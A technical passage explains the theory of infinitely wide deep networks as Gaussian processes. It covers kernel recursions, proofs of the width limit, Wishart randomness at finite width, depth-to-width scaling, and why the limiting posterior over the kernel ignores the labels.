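If the biases are zero and $\sigma_w^2=2$, this becomes the recursion of Cho and Saul:

$$K^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\frac1\pi\sqrt{K^{(\ell-1)}(x,x)\,K^{(\ell-1)}(x',x')}\;J_1\big(\theta^{(\ell)}\big).$$

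The right-hand side depends on the inputs, the activation function, the number of layers and the two variances. It contains no labels, and no sampled weights because the expectation averages over them. Two people with the same images but opposite labels would compute identical tables for every hidden layer, without building a network.

Take two perpendicular vectors of length one and, to keep the numbers simple, start from $K^{(0)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'=0$ without dividing by $d$. The entry for each input with itself stays at 1 throughout. At the first layer $\theta=\pi/2$, so $J_1=1$ and the similarity becomes $1/\pi\approx0.318$. This corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees, or 1.247 radians. At the second layer

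$$K^{(2)}(x,x')=\frac{0.948+(3.142-1.247)\times0.318}{3.142}\approx0.494.$$

The angle is now about 60 degrees, and the third layer raises the similarity to 0.605.

Few activation functions give a closed-form recursion like this one. For tanh, Lee and colleagues compute a grid of two-dimensional Gaussian integrals once and interpolate between its values, so each further layer requires one lookup per pair of inputs.

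### What repeated layers do to similarities

The similarity in the example keeps rising. The table below extends the example to ten layers and adds some other cases. All inputs have length one, the biases are zero, and every layer uses the same activation.

| Layers | ReLU, perpendicular inputs | ReLU, opposite inputs | Step, perpendicular inputs | Step, nearly identical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
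| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.318 | 0.667 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.494 | 0.732 | 0.859 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.789 | 0.791 |

Under ReLU, the similarity of every pair of inputs drifts towards 1, and the gap eventually shrinks like $1/\ell^2$. Perpendicular inputs reach about 0.996 after 100 layers. Step units bring dissimilar inputs together but push nearly identical ones apart, and all pairs of distinct inputs end up near 0.79. In both cases, a sufficiently deep kernel treats all pairs of different inputs almost alike, so it retains very little information about them.

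Lee and colleagues relate this to earlier work on how signals travel through random networks. For tanh, the outcome depends on the weight and bias variances. If the biases dominate, all inputs converge to the same representation, because every input receives the same biases (the "ordered" phase). If the weights dominate, similar inputs become dissimilar, as they do with step units (the "chaotic" phase). A critical line separates the two phases, and on it the kernel approaches its limit much more slowly. For ReLU, inputs converge on both sides of the line, and the two sides differ in the size of the activities. Without biases, each layer multiplies $K(x,x)$ by $\sigma_w^2/2$, so ten layers shrink it by a factor of 1,024 if the weight variance is 1 and increase it by the same factor if the weight variance is 4.

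In tests on images, Lee and colleagues found that the Gaussian process was accurate near the critical line and poor far from it, with a sharper drop for deeper kernels. They explain that the data can affect predictions only through the difference between the kernel and its infinitely deep limit, which becomes too small for the computer to represent as depth increases. With ReLU units and 100 to 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the best kernel on held-out data had 100 layers, but with 50,000 digits it had only one.

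The ReLU recursion has another property that matters for representation learning. For inputs of equal length, it replaces the cosine of the angle between two inputs, $c=\cos\theta$, by $J_1(\theta)/\pi$. The slope of this map is

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\frac{J_1(\theta)}{\pi}=\frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi},$$

which is never negative. The map therefore never changes the order of similarities. If the pixels of a red car are closer in angle to those of a red barn than to those of a blue car, the red car and the barn are the more similar pair at every layer, however deep the network. As Matthews and colleagues note, the inner products of the raw inputs are enough to compute the whole deep kernel. Given enough examples, a Gaussian process can still separate cars from barns, but its hidden layers do not help by bringing the two cars together. In a fully connected ReLU network of infinite width, depth only bends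 the scale on which the kernel measures angles.

### Support vector machines rather than Bayesian networks

Cho and Saul derived the recursion differently, starting from support vector machines. These separate two classes by the widest possible margin and use the inputs only through a kernel. Every kernel is the inner product of some feature vectors, $k(x,x')=\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$. They reasoned that if $\Phi$ imitates one layer of a large network, then $\Phi(\Phi(x))$ should imitate two. This composition achieves little for familiar kernels. The linear kernel stays the same, and a polynomial kernel of degree $m$ becomes one of degree $m^2$. For the arc-cosine kernels, composition produces the recursion above.

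Matthews and colleagues call this an "erroneous argument" for a correct recursion, because $\Phi$ takes a vector with $d$ components and may return one with infinitely many, so it cannot accept its own output. This criticism of the notation is fair, but the problem is easy to fix because the closed form of the kernel uses only lengths and angles and so applies to vectors of any dimension. A more serious gap is that composing feature maps shows nothing about random networks of finite width. Cho and Saul derived the one-layer kernel as the limit of a wide random layer, citing Neal and Williams, but for deeper networks they offered only the intuition that the composed kernel should mimic such a network.

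Cho and Saul compared the kernels with deep belief nets, the deep networks of the day, which learn their layers one at a time without labels before supervised fine-tuning. They chose four image datasets on which earlier researchers had found the largest gaps between deep and shallow methods. In *rectangles-image* the task is to decide whether a rectangle is wider than it is tall, and in *convex* whether a white region is convex. The other two contain handwritten digits, one on backgrounds of random pixels and the other on patches of photographs. For the digits, they used what they called multilayer kernel machines instead of ordinary support vector machines. The table gives their test errors in per cent, as a range over all the arc-cosine kernels they reported, next to the best earlier results.

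| Dataset | Method of Cho and Saul | Error | Support vector machine, squared exponential kernel | Deep belief net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rectangles-image* | Support vector machine | 22.36–25.64 | 24.04 | 22.50 |
| *convex* | Support vector machine | 17.15–20.51 | 19.13 | 18.63 |
| Digits on random pixels | Multilayer kernel machine | 6.36–7.52 | 14.58 | 6.73 |
| Digits on photographs | Multilayer kernel machine | 18.43–29.79 | 22.61 | 16.31 |

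On *rectangles-image*, the best of the 18 arc-cosine kernels beat the deep belief net by only 0.14 points. With 50,000 test images, each error rate has a standard error of about 0.19 points, so this was at best a tie. The 1.5-point lead on *convex* is much too large to come from the choice of test images, though picking the best of 18 results still biases the comparison towards the kernels. A fixed kernel could therefore match a trained deep network on some tasks designed to favour depth. Multilayer kernels often did better than single-layer ones.

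The multilayer kernels worked well only when every layer above the first used the ReLU kernel. Cho and Saul suggest that the other kernels lose or distort the lengths of the inputs. This is plausible for degree 2, where doubling an input's length multiplies its kernel value with itself by 256 after two layers. It is less convincing for step units. A step kernel at the first layer removes all lengths, and the ReLU layers above it cannot restore them, yet such combinations stayed within the range in the table. A better explanation may be that repeated step kernels tend to push nearly identical inputs apart.

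Unlike the recursion alone, multilayer kernel machines use the labels to choose what each layer passes on. Cho and Saul first ranked the input features by how much information each carried about the class, and kept only as many as gave the best nearest-neighbour classification on held-out data. They then applied kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in the kernel's feature space, and pruned the resulting components in the same way. They repeated the analysis and pruning for up to five layers, then learned a distance measure for classifying the output. The best machine for digits on backgrounds of random pixels kept 300 input features, then 90, 105, 136, 126 and 240 components at successive layers.

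Different labels would have led to different pruning, so the next layer would have computed its kernel from different features. This is representation learning, although it happens outside the kernel formula. Cho and Saul report that feature selection helped significantly with photographic backgrounds but only slightly with random pixels. They also tried plain support vector machines with arc-cosine kernels on multiclass problems, and found that these did poorly compared with both kinds of deep model. They presumed this was because the training did not share information across classes. Neal had noticed a similar loss in infinite networks, where each output learns separately.

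### Taking the widths to infinity

Proving that a deep Bayesian network has this kernel in the wide limit involves a difficulty that doesn't arise with one hidden layer, where the hidden units are exactly independent. In a network with two hidden layers, the second-layer units all receive the activities of the same first layer. They are independent given the first-layer kernel, but that kernel is random at finite width, so they are dependent without conditioning on it, just like two outputs that share a hidden layer of finite width.

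Widening the second layer alone does not help. Suppose the first layer has $N_1$ linear units, the second has infinitely many, the biases are zero, and all variances are scaled so that the output has variance 1. The output is then Gaussian given the first-layer kernel, whose variance is $2/N_1$. Averaging over this kernel gives

$$\mathbb E[f(x)^4]=3\Big(1+\frac{2}{N_1}\Big),$$

compared with 3 for a Gaussian. With ten units in the first layer, the fourth moment is 3.6 even though the second layer is infinitely wide. The output becomes Gaussian only if the lower kernel stops being random, and the same holds at every level of a deeper network. This is why the induction has to establish, layer by layer, that each kernel has become deterministic before it moves to the next.

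The simplest way to ensure this is to send the widths to infinity one at a time, starting from the bottom. After $N_1\to\infty$, the pre-activations of the second layer are exactly Gaussian and independent across units. The ordinary central limit theorem then applies to the third layer as $N_2\to\infty$, and so on up to the output. According to Matthews and colleagues, Hazan and Jaakkola introduced this inductive step in 2015 and were the first to construct a Gaussian process from more than one hidden layer. Lee and colleagues extended the argument to any number of layers, with general activations and biases, and identified the result as the exact prior of a deep Bayesian network. This gave Cho and Saul's kernels a Bayesian interpretation and meant that the Gaussian process formulas for the mean and variance give exact Bayesian predictions for an infinitely wide deep network.

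No real network has an infinite first layer below a finite second one, however, and limits can depend on the order in which they are taken. For example, $N_1/(N_1+N_2)$ tends to 1 if $N_1$ goes to infinity first, tends to 0 if $N_2$ does, and is always one half if the two are equal. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, therefore treat the layer-by-layer argument as a source of intuition that guarantees nothing about large finite networks. Lee and colleagues partly answer this objection in an appendix, where they write the network's prior as a chain of random kernels, each depending only on the one below. They observe that the distribution of each kernel, given the one below, concentrates on a single value as its layer widens, whatever the order in which the layers widen.

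Novak and colleagues turn this idea into a proof for widths that grow together. Write $F$ for the map from one limiting kernel to the next, and $\hat K^{(\ell)}$ for the empirical kernel of layer $\ell$. Then

$$\hat K^{(\ell)}=F\big(\hat K^{(\ell-1)}\big)+\text{sampling error}.$$

With Gaussian weights, the units of layer $\ell$ are independent given $\hat K^{(\ell-1)}$, so the sampling error in the layer's kernel goes to zero as the layer widens. Because $F$ is continuous, $F$ is close to its correct value when the lower kernel is close to its limit. The lower kernel changes as the widths grow, so the sampling error has to be small for every kernel in a neighbourhood of the limit, not just at the limit. Novak and colleagues prove this for activations whose slope grows no faster than an exponential. Their theorem does not cover step units, which are discontinuous. The input kernel is known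 exactly, so each layer's kernel in turn converges to its value in the recursion. The outputs are Gaussian given the top kernel, so their unconditional distribution becomes Gaussian as that kernel converges.

Matthews and colleagues prove the limit by a different method. They treat the output as a sum over the units of the last hidden layer. These units are dependent but exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them does not change their joint distribution. A central limit theorem from 1958 covers such sums if the terms are uncorrelated, their third moments do not grow too fast, and the squares of any two terms become uncorrelated in the limit. The last condition depends on the kernel of the layer below. As long as the units share a random kernel, the squares of their contributions tend to be large together, and this stops only when the kernel settles to a fixed value. Most of the proof verifies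 this condition layer by layer, from the bottom up. The theorem allows the layers to grow at very different rates, for example with widths $n$, $n^2$ and $n^3$. An earlier version by the same group required ReLU units and particular growth rates.

They also checked the prediction by simulation. For each of several depths and widths, they drew 2,000 random ReLU networks, recorded the outputs on ten inputs, and measured the distance from the predicted Gaussian process with a statistical test for comparing samples. The distance shrank with width at every depth, but more slowly in deeper networks, as one would expect if each layer adds its own sampling error to the errors it inherits. The theorems cover only networks whose depth stays fixed as their widths grow, a restriction that Hanin states explicitly.

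### Convolutional, recurrent and other networks

Few practitioners use fully connected networks on images. In a convolutional network, each channel applies the same small filter at every position of the image. Different channels have independent filters, so the number of channels can act as the width. Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*, extend the layer-by-layer induction to this case. At each layer they sum the kernel entries over the patch of positions that a filter covers, then apply the ReLU formula of Cho and Saul at each position. Computing one entry for a pair of images takes about as much computation as running a network with a single filter per layer. The kernel of a 32-layer residual network, whose layers add their output to their input, misclassified 0.84 per cent of MNIST digits, which they reported as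 a record for Gaussian processes with so few adjustable constants.

Convolutional networks share filters across positions, so when an object moves within the image, the hidden activities move with it. This property is one of the main reasons for using convolutions. Novak and colleagues show that the Gaussian process limit, which already lacks representation learning, also loses this property if the network has no pooling, the step that averages activities over positions. Without pooling, the weights above each position are independent, so the output kernel depends only on the similarity between two images at the same position. Filter sharing affects only the similarities between different positions, so a network with separate filters at every position has the same limit.

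With pooling, the kernel uses the other entries again and becomes insensitive to shifts, but storing those entries takes a lot of memory. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 positions, so each pair of images needs about a million entries. Novak and colleagues avoid storing them by drawing many finite networks at random and averaging their empirical kernels.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time, are harder to analyze. They apply the same weight matrix at every step, so the activities at one step already carry information about the weights used at the next. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, points out that the usual induction then fails because, given the earlier activities, the weights are no longer independent Gaussians. The earlier *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) notes that Daniely and colleagues proved similar results for kernels in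 2016, but only for feedforward networks without shared weights.

Yang solves this by describing a network as a short program with three operations: multiplying a vector by a random matrix, adding vectors, and applying a function to each component. The central theorem covers every such program. If we apply any reasonable function to each unit's components of all the vectors computed before a nonlinearity, and average the results over the units, the average converges as the width grows to an expectation under a Gaussian whose covariance follows from a recursion like the one above. The kernel of a layer is one such average, so it converges too. The output weights must be independent of everything else, and the activations may grow faster than an exponential, though not as fast as $e^{x^2}$. With a mild extension for functions that depend on averages over the layer, the result covers recurrent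 networks, attention, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. It does not cover networks that use both a matrix and its transpose to compute their output, which Yang defers to later work.

Yang tested the predictions on a recurrent network, a transformer and two other architectures, drawing 100 random networks at each of nine widths from 32 to 8,192. In every case the relative distance between the empirical and limiting kernels fell roughly as one over the square root of the width. The recurrent kernel also shows how much structure an architecture can supply without training. Yang passed two sentences through it, both about a brown fox that jumps over a dog, but the second also calls the fox "quick" and the dog "lazy". The words "dog" and "lazy" have quite different input vectors, but the kernel gives a high similarity between the first sentence read up to "dog" and the second read up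 to "lazy", because the words before them are nearly the same. This similarity depends on context, as a useful representation of language should, but it would be the same for any task and any set of labels.

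## How random the kernel is at finite width

The kernel's variation at finite width is easiest to calculate for a deep linear network, whose activation function leaves its input unchanged. In such a network, the variation depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width.

### Why a random kernel makes the output non-Gaussian

The two-stage argument for one hidden layer works at any depth, so the prior over outputs is again a mixture of Gaussians. With $\sigma_w=1$ and no output bias, the covariance of each Gaussian is one possible value of $\hat K$, the empirical kernel of the top hidden layer. The distribution of the random matrix $\hat K$ therefore determines the distribution of the outputs, so Li, Nica and Roy (2022) study only this matrix in *The Neural Covariance SDE*.

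The fourth moment shows how the spread of the kernel affects the output. A Gaussian with variance $\hat K$ has fourth moment $3\hat K^2$, so at a single input

$$\mathbb E[f^4]=3\,\mathbb E[\hat K^2]=3\,\big(\mathbb E\hat K\big)^2+3\operatorname{var}(\hat K).$$

A Gaussian output would have only the first term. For four inputs, the excess over the Gaussian value is

$$\operatorname{cov}(\hat K_{12},\hat K_{34})+\operatorname{cov}(\hat K_{13},\hat K_{24})+\operatorname{cov}(\hat K_{14},\hat K_{23}),$$

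where $\hat K_{ij}$ is the entry for inputs $i$ and $j$. Statisticians call this excess the fourth cumulant. Lu (2023), in *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks*, uses it as the signature of non-Gaussian output. For one hidden layer of cosine units and a single input, Lu finds a value of $3/(2N)$, which corresponds to a kernel variance of $1/(2N)$.

The output at a single input can be exactly Gaussian even when the kernel is random, however. The threshold units from the section on one hidden layer always have activity $+1$ or $-1$, so $\hat K(x,x)=1$ in every draw and the output at any one input is Gaussian, even with ten units. For two different inputs, $\hat K(x,x')$ still varies between draws. The sum $f(x)+f(x')$ has variance $2+2\hat K(x,x')$ given the hidden layer, so it is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which is not Gaussian.

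In *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021) derive the exact density of the output at a single input for ReLU networks of any widths without biases. The density is a weighted sum with one term for each possible number of active units in each layer. The output also has a positive probability of being exactly zero, because all the units in a layer can be inactive and pass nothing on. With ten layers of ten units, this happens in about 1 per cent of draws. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) rewrites the rest of the density as an explicit mixture of normal distributions with different scales.

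### The Wishart distribution of one layer

Consider one hidden layer of $N$ linear units with standard scaling and no biases, and collect the activities of unit $j$ on all $P$ inputs in a vector $h_j$. Each activity is a weighted sum of input components with Gaussian weights, so $h_j$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $K^{(0)}$, the kernel of the inputs. The units have separate weights, so these vectors are independent. The empirical kernel is

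$$\hat K=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}h_jh_j^{\top}.$$

This is by definition a Wishart-distributed matrix, with $N$ degrees of freedom and mean $K^{(0)}$. If $N\ge P$ and $K^{(0)}$ is invertible, its log density is

$$\log p(\hat K)=\frac{N-P-1}{2}\log|\hat K|-\frac N2\log|K^{(0)}|-\frac N2\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\big(K^{(0)}\big)^{-1}\hat K\Big)+\text{const}.$$

With fewer units than inputs, $\hat K$ has rank at most $N$ and no such density exists. Aitchison warns that the most probable matrix summarizes this distribution poorly, since the distribution is heavily skewed when $N$ is close to $P$. The density peaks at $\frac{N-P-1}{N}K^{(0)}$, which is zero if $N=P+1$, although the mean is still $K^{(0)}$.

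The covariance of the entries follows from a standard identity for four jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero:

$$\mathbb E[h_ih_kh_lh_m]=K^{(0)}_{ik}K^{(0)}_{lm}+K^{(0)}_{il}K^{(0)}_{km}+K^{(0)}_{im}K^{(0)}_{kl}.$$

The first term on the right is the product of the means of $h_ih_k$ and $h_lh_m$, so subtracting it leaves their covariance. Averaging over $N$ independent units divides the covariance by $N$:

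$$\operatorname{cov}(\hat K_{ik},\hat K_{lm})=\frac1N\Big(K^{(0)}_{il}K^{(0)}_{km}+K^{(0)}_{im}K^{(0)}_{kl}\Big).$$

For an input of unit length, with $K^{(0)}(x,x)=1$, the kernel entry that compares the input with itself has variance $2/N$, so its standard deviation is about 0.45 with 10 units, 0.14 with 100 and 0.045 with 1,000. For two perpendicular inputs of unit length, the entry that compares them has variance $1/N$, so its standard deviation is about 0.32, 0.10 and 0.03 at the same widths.

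In the earlier prediction example, raising a kernel entry from 0.8 to 0.95 changed the prediction from 1.28 to 1.52. In a linear layer where that entry has mean 0.8, its variance is $(0.8^2+1)/N$. With 100 units, the standard deviation is 0.13, so 0.95 is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 units, the standard deviation falls to 0.013, and 0.95 is almost twelve standard deviations above the mean. Whether the labels could still move the kernel that far depends on how much the change would increase the likelihood.

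### How the variance grows with depth

In a deep linear network the same reasoning applies at every layer. Given the kernel of layer $\ell-1$, the kernel of layer $\ell$ is again Wishart, with the lower kernel as its mean. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, write the step as

$$\hat K^{(\ell)}=\hat K^{(\ell-1)}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,\big(\hat K^{(\ell-1)}\big)^{1/2}\,\xi_\ell\,\big(\hat K^{(\ell-1)}\big)^{1/2},$$

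where $\xi_\ell$ is a random symmetric matrix with mean zero, independent of the layers below. The kernel performs a random walk as it moves up the network. Each layer adds a fresh error to whatever kernel it receives, and no later layer corrects it. Since each error has mean zero given everything below, errors from different layers are uncorrelated and their variances add.

If the lower kernel is still close to $K^{(0)}$, each layer contributes roughly the one-layer covariance. Aitchison's formula for the kernel of the top hidden layer is then

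$$\operatorname{cov}\big(\hat K^{(L)}_{ik},\hat K^{(L)}_{lm}\big)\approx\frac LN\Big(K^{(0)}_{il}K^{(0)}_{km}+K^{(0)}_{im}K^{(0)}_{kl}\Big).$$

This approximation ignores errors of order $1/N^2$, which is reasonable only when $L$ is much smaller than $N$. For a single input there is also an exact result. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, show that each layer multiplies the kernel entry by an independent factor $\chi^2_N/N$, the average of $N$ squared standard Gaussians. Each factor has mean 1 and mean square $1+2/N$, so for an input of unit length

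$$\operatorname{var}\big(\hat K^{(L)}(x,x)\big)=\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)^L-1\approx\frac{2L}{N}.$$

For ReLU units, the same argument applies with $5/N$ in place of $2/N$, if we set $\sigma_w^2=2$ to keep the mean at 1. The squared activities vary more because half of them are zero on average. Noci and colleagues obtain the corresponding ratio of the output's fourth moment to its squared variance, $3(1+5/N)^L$. The table gives the standard deviation of the kernel entry, whose mean is 1 in every row.

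| Hidden layers | Width | Linear, approximate | Linear, exact | ReLU, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 0.177 | 0.178 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.41 | 2.50 | 11.4 |

A linear network with 16 layers of 1,024 units has almost the same spread as one with a single layer of 64 units, because both have a depth-to-width ratio of 1/64. In the ReLU network with 16 layers of 64 units, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since the kernel entry can't be negative, this indicates a very skewed distribution. Most such networks have an entry well below 1, and a few have a very large one.

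Aitchison checked the approximation by sampling 10,000 linear networks from the prior and measuring the variance of the kernel for a single input, varying the width at depths of 1 and 16 and the depth at widths of 64 and 1,024. The variance was proportional to depth and inversely proportional to width, as predicted when the width is much larger than the depth. Outside that range, the approximation is less accurate. At depth 16 and width 64, it gives a variance of 0.50, whereas the exact formula gives 0.64.

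If the layers have different widths, $L/N$ becomes the sum of the reciprocal widths, $1/N_1+\dots+1/N_L$. Lu credits Yaida with the corresponding result for the fourth cumulant of deep networks. The narrowest layers contribute the most to this sum. For example, with widths of 1,000, 10 and 1,000, the sum is 0.102, and 0.1 of that comes from the middle layer. Widening the other two layers would therefore barely make the kernel less random.

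With nonlinear units, the variance still falls as $1/N$, but each layer also transforms the errors from the layer before. A ReLU layer leaves an error in the overall size of the kernel unchanged but shrinks an error in the cosine similarity of two inputs, because the slope of the ReLU recursion, $(\pi-\theta)/\pi$, is less than 1 for distinct inputs. So much of the randomness that accumulates in a deep ReLU network is in the scale of the activities, which is of little use for telling which inputs belong together.

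### Shared weights in convolutional networks

Novak and colleagues found that without pooling, a convolutional network has the same infinite limit as a locally connected one, which has separate filters at every position. At finite width the two can differ considerably. Let $\hat K_r$ be the kernel entry at position $r$ for one image. A final layer that reads all $S$ positions with independent weights uses the average of these entries, whose variance is

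$$\operatorname{var}\Big(\frac1S\sum_{r}\hat K_r\Big)=\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{r,u}\operatorname{cov}\big(\hat K_r,\hat K_u\big).$$

In a locally connected network, the filters at different positions are independent, so only the $S$ terms with $r=u$ are nonzero and the variance falls by a factor of $S$. A convolutional network uses the same random filters at every position. If the image looks similar at each position, the errors are similar too, so all $S^2$ terms contribute and averaging removes little of the variance.

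Suppose a network has one linear hidden layer with 100 channels, and its input is an image with 32 positions that all look the same. The kernel at each position has variance 0.02. With shared filters, the kernel's average over the positions also has variance 0.02, because the error is the same at every position. With separate filters, as in a locally connected network, the average has variance $0.02/32$, and the standard deviation drops from 0.14 to 0.025. This makes the locally connected network's kernel as predictable as that of a convolutional network with 3,200 channels.

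Aitchison's simulations with white noise and uniform images, which have the same content at every position, are consistent with this explanation. For convolutional networks and uniform images, the variance increased in proportion to depth and did not fall as the images grew larger. For white noise, or with locally connected layers, it was almost constant with depth and fell with image size. Photographs lie between white noise and uniform images, since neighbouring patches are often alike but distant ones need not be. Shared weights therefore probably have an advantage on photographs, but a smaller one than on uniform images.

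### When depth grows in proportion to width

The theorems for deep networks keep the depth $L$ fixed as the width $N$ grows. If both grow with $L/N$ approaching a constant $T$, the variance for a single input to a linear network approaches $e^{2T}-1$ instead of zero, so the prior over the kernel is not a point mass even at infinite width.

Hanin and Nica show that the limiting distribution of the kernel entry is log-normal. In a linear network, the entry's logarithm is a sum of $L$ independent terms, each with mean about $-1/N$ and variance about $2/N$, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian with mean $-T$ and variance $2T$. For ReLU units, the mean and variance are $-5T/2$ and $5T$. When depth equals width, the median entry is 0.37 in a linear network and 0.08 in a ReLU network, though the mean is 1 in both. The result holds for a broad class of symmetric weight distributions,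 including Gaussian ones.

The result depends on how width and depth go to infinity. If the width goes to infinity first, each factor in the product becomes 1, and the kernel is fixed at any depth. If the depth goes to infinity first at constant width, the kernel entry of almost every network tends to zero. If both grow together, the kernel entry follows the log-normal distribution.

Noci and colleagues distinguish three cases for ReLU networks with a single input. If depth grows more slowly than width, for example as $\sqrt N$, the output still becomes Gaussian. If depth grows in proportion to width, the moments of the output approach those of a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one. If depth grows faster than width, the fourth and higher even moments diverge. In the proportional case they proved only that the moments converge, which does not determine the limiting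 distribution because different distributions can share these moments. Li, Nica and Roy showed that the kernel entry itself converges in distribution, which does determine it. Noci and colleagues also drew 10,000 samples at a width of 100 and depths from 1 to 50. The output became less Gaussian as depth increased, but the predicted mixture still fit it closely.

In this limit, an ordinary ReLU network also loses the differences between inputs. Even the infinite-width recursion makes all inputs more similar with depth, and Li and colleagues found that finite networks do so faster. Random errors sometimes push the similarity of two inputs close to 1, where the errors become so small that the similarity rarely falls again. At any positive ratio of depth to width, the limiting network gives all inputs of equal length the same random output. Its kernel is random, but only its overall size can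 vary, so conditioning on the labels could not make it group some inputs together and separate others.

To avoid this collapse, Li and colleagues make each layer almost linear. Their modified ReLU has slope $1+c_+/\sqrt N$ for positive inputs and $1+c_-/\sqrt N$ for negative ones. If the slopes approach 1 more slowly than this, and differ from each other, the inputs still merge. If they approach 1 faster, the limit is that of a linear network. At exactly this rate, the kernel $V$ follows a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that drifts while it receives continual random shocks. With $t=\ell/N$ as the time,

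$$dV_t=b(V_t)\,dt+\Sigma(V_t)^{1/2}\,dB_t,\qquad \Sigma_{ik,lm}=V_{il}V_{km}+V_{im}V_{kl},$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion. The random part has the same covariance as a single Wishart step, apart from the factor $1/N$. The drift comes from the nonlinearity:

$$b_{ik}=\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2}\Big(\frac{J_1(\theta_{ik})}{\pi}-\cos\theta_{ik}\Big)\sqrt{V_{ii}V_{kk}},$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the current angle between inputs $i$ and $k$. The bracket is the change that one ordinary ReLU layer makes to the cosine, so the nonlinearity of Cho and Saul's recursion now acts gradually over many layers.

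In simulations of 8,192 networks with 150 layers of 150 units, this equation closely matched the distribution of the similarity between two inputs. The infinite-width version, which has no random shocks, predicted a single value instead of the wide, skewed distribution in the simulations. This is good evidence that the equation describes random networks with modified activations. But many practical networks are far wider than they are deep, and the variance formula with a small $L/N$ is more relevant to them.

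A large training set can make the kernel's randomness matter even when depth is small compared with width. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues study a linear network whose depth $L$ and width $N$ grow in proportion, and then let the number of inputs $P$ grow as well, with $LP/N$ approaching a constant. One of their examples has a width of 10,000, five layers and 200 perpendicular inputs, so $LP/N=0.1$. Each diagonal entry of the kernel has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. Yet the eigenvalues of the whole matrix, which would all be 1 at infinite width, spread from about 0.5 to 1.8 according to the limiting formula. As $P$ grows, the distribution of the eigenvalues becomes predictable, but the eigenvectors remain random.

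Depth can also preserve randomness when width doesn't grow. In a deep Gaussian process, each layer applies a function drawn from a Gaussian process to the output of the layer below. *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?* (Kozdoba and Mannor, 2026) proves that with squared exponential kernels, the prior converges to a non-Gaussian distribution as layers are added if the length scale is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the prior collapses to constant functions.

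These results describe networks before they see any labels. Li and colleagues observe that conditioning their limit on training data is not straightforward, because the Gaussian process formulas require a single kernel and the limit does not have one. Linear networks are an exception. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) gives exact formulas for their posterior predictions at any finite width and depth when the labels have no noise.

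## Why the posterior over the kernel ignores the labels

At infinite width, the prior over the kernel is a point mass at the limiting kernel $K_\infty$. Conditioning on the labels leaves a point mass unchanged, so the posterior over the kernel does not depend on the labels.

### Conditioning before the limit

The proof takes the width to infinity first and then conditions on the labels. This can give a different answer from computing the posterior at finite width and then letting the width grow. The second order matches real networks, which have finite width and a prior over the kernel with some spread.

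Suppose again that the kernel entry for two training inputs is either 0.8 or 0.2, with a noise variance of 0.25, but that 0.2 now has prior probability $2^{-N}$. As the width $N$ grows, the prior approaches a point mass at 0.8. Labels of 1 and $-1$ on the two inputs are about 2.8 times as likely under 0.2 as under 0.8. With one output, the posterior odds on 0.2 are about $2.8\times2^{-N}$, which go to zero, so the short proof gives the right answer. With $N$ outputs that all have the labels 1 and $-1$, the likelihood ratio becomes $2.8^N$ and the posterior odds are about $1.4^N$, which grow without bound. The posterior therefore approaches a point mass at 0.2, despite the prior.

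The short proof therefore also requires that the evidence from the labels not grow as fast as the prior tightens. To check this, we need the prior over kernels at finite width.

### Log-prior against log-likelihood

Yang and colleagues do this calculation for deep Gaussian processes with $N$ units per layer. Aitchison explains that such a model is equivalent to a network that alternates infinitely wide nonlinear layers with linear layers of width $N$. This model is useful because its prior over kernels is known exactly. Given the kernel of layer $\ell-1$, the kernel of layer $\ell$ has a Wishart distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom and mean $F(K^{(\ell-1)})$, where $F$ is again the map from one limiting kernel to the next.

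The result is easiest to read in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,dz.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For Gaussians over $P$ inputs with mean zero and covariances $A$ and $B$, it equals

$$D(A\,\|\,B)=\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{Tr}(B^{-1}A)-\log|B^{-1}A|-P\Big].$$

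Rearranging the Wishart density gives

$$\log p\big(K^{(\ell)}\mid K^{(\ell-1)}\big)=-N\,D\big(K^{(\ell)}\,\big\|\,F(K^{(\ell-1)})\big)-\frac{P+1}{2}\log\big|K^{(\ell)}\big|+\text{const}.$$

Adding the layers and the likelihood gives the log-posterior over all the kernels:

$$\log p\big(K^{(1)},\dots,K^{(L)}\mid X,y\big)=\log p\big(y\mid K^{(L)}\big)-N\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}D\big(K^{(\ell)}\,\big\|\,F(K^{(\ell-1)})\big)-\frac{P+1}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log\big|K^{(\ell)}\big|+\text{const}.$$

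Only the sum of divergences has a factor of $N$. The labels appear only in the first term, which does not depend on the network's width for given kernels. When we divide by $N$ and take the infinite-width limit, the label term and the determinants vanish, leaving only the divergences.
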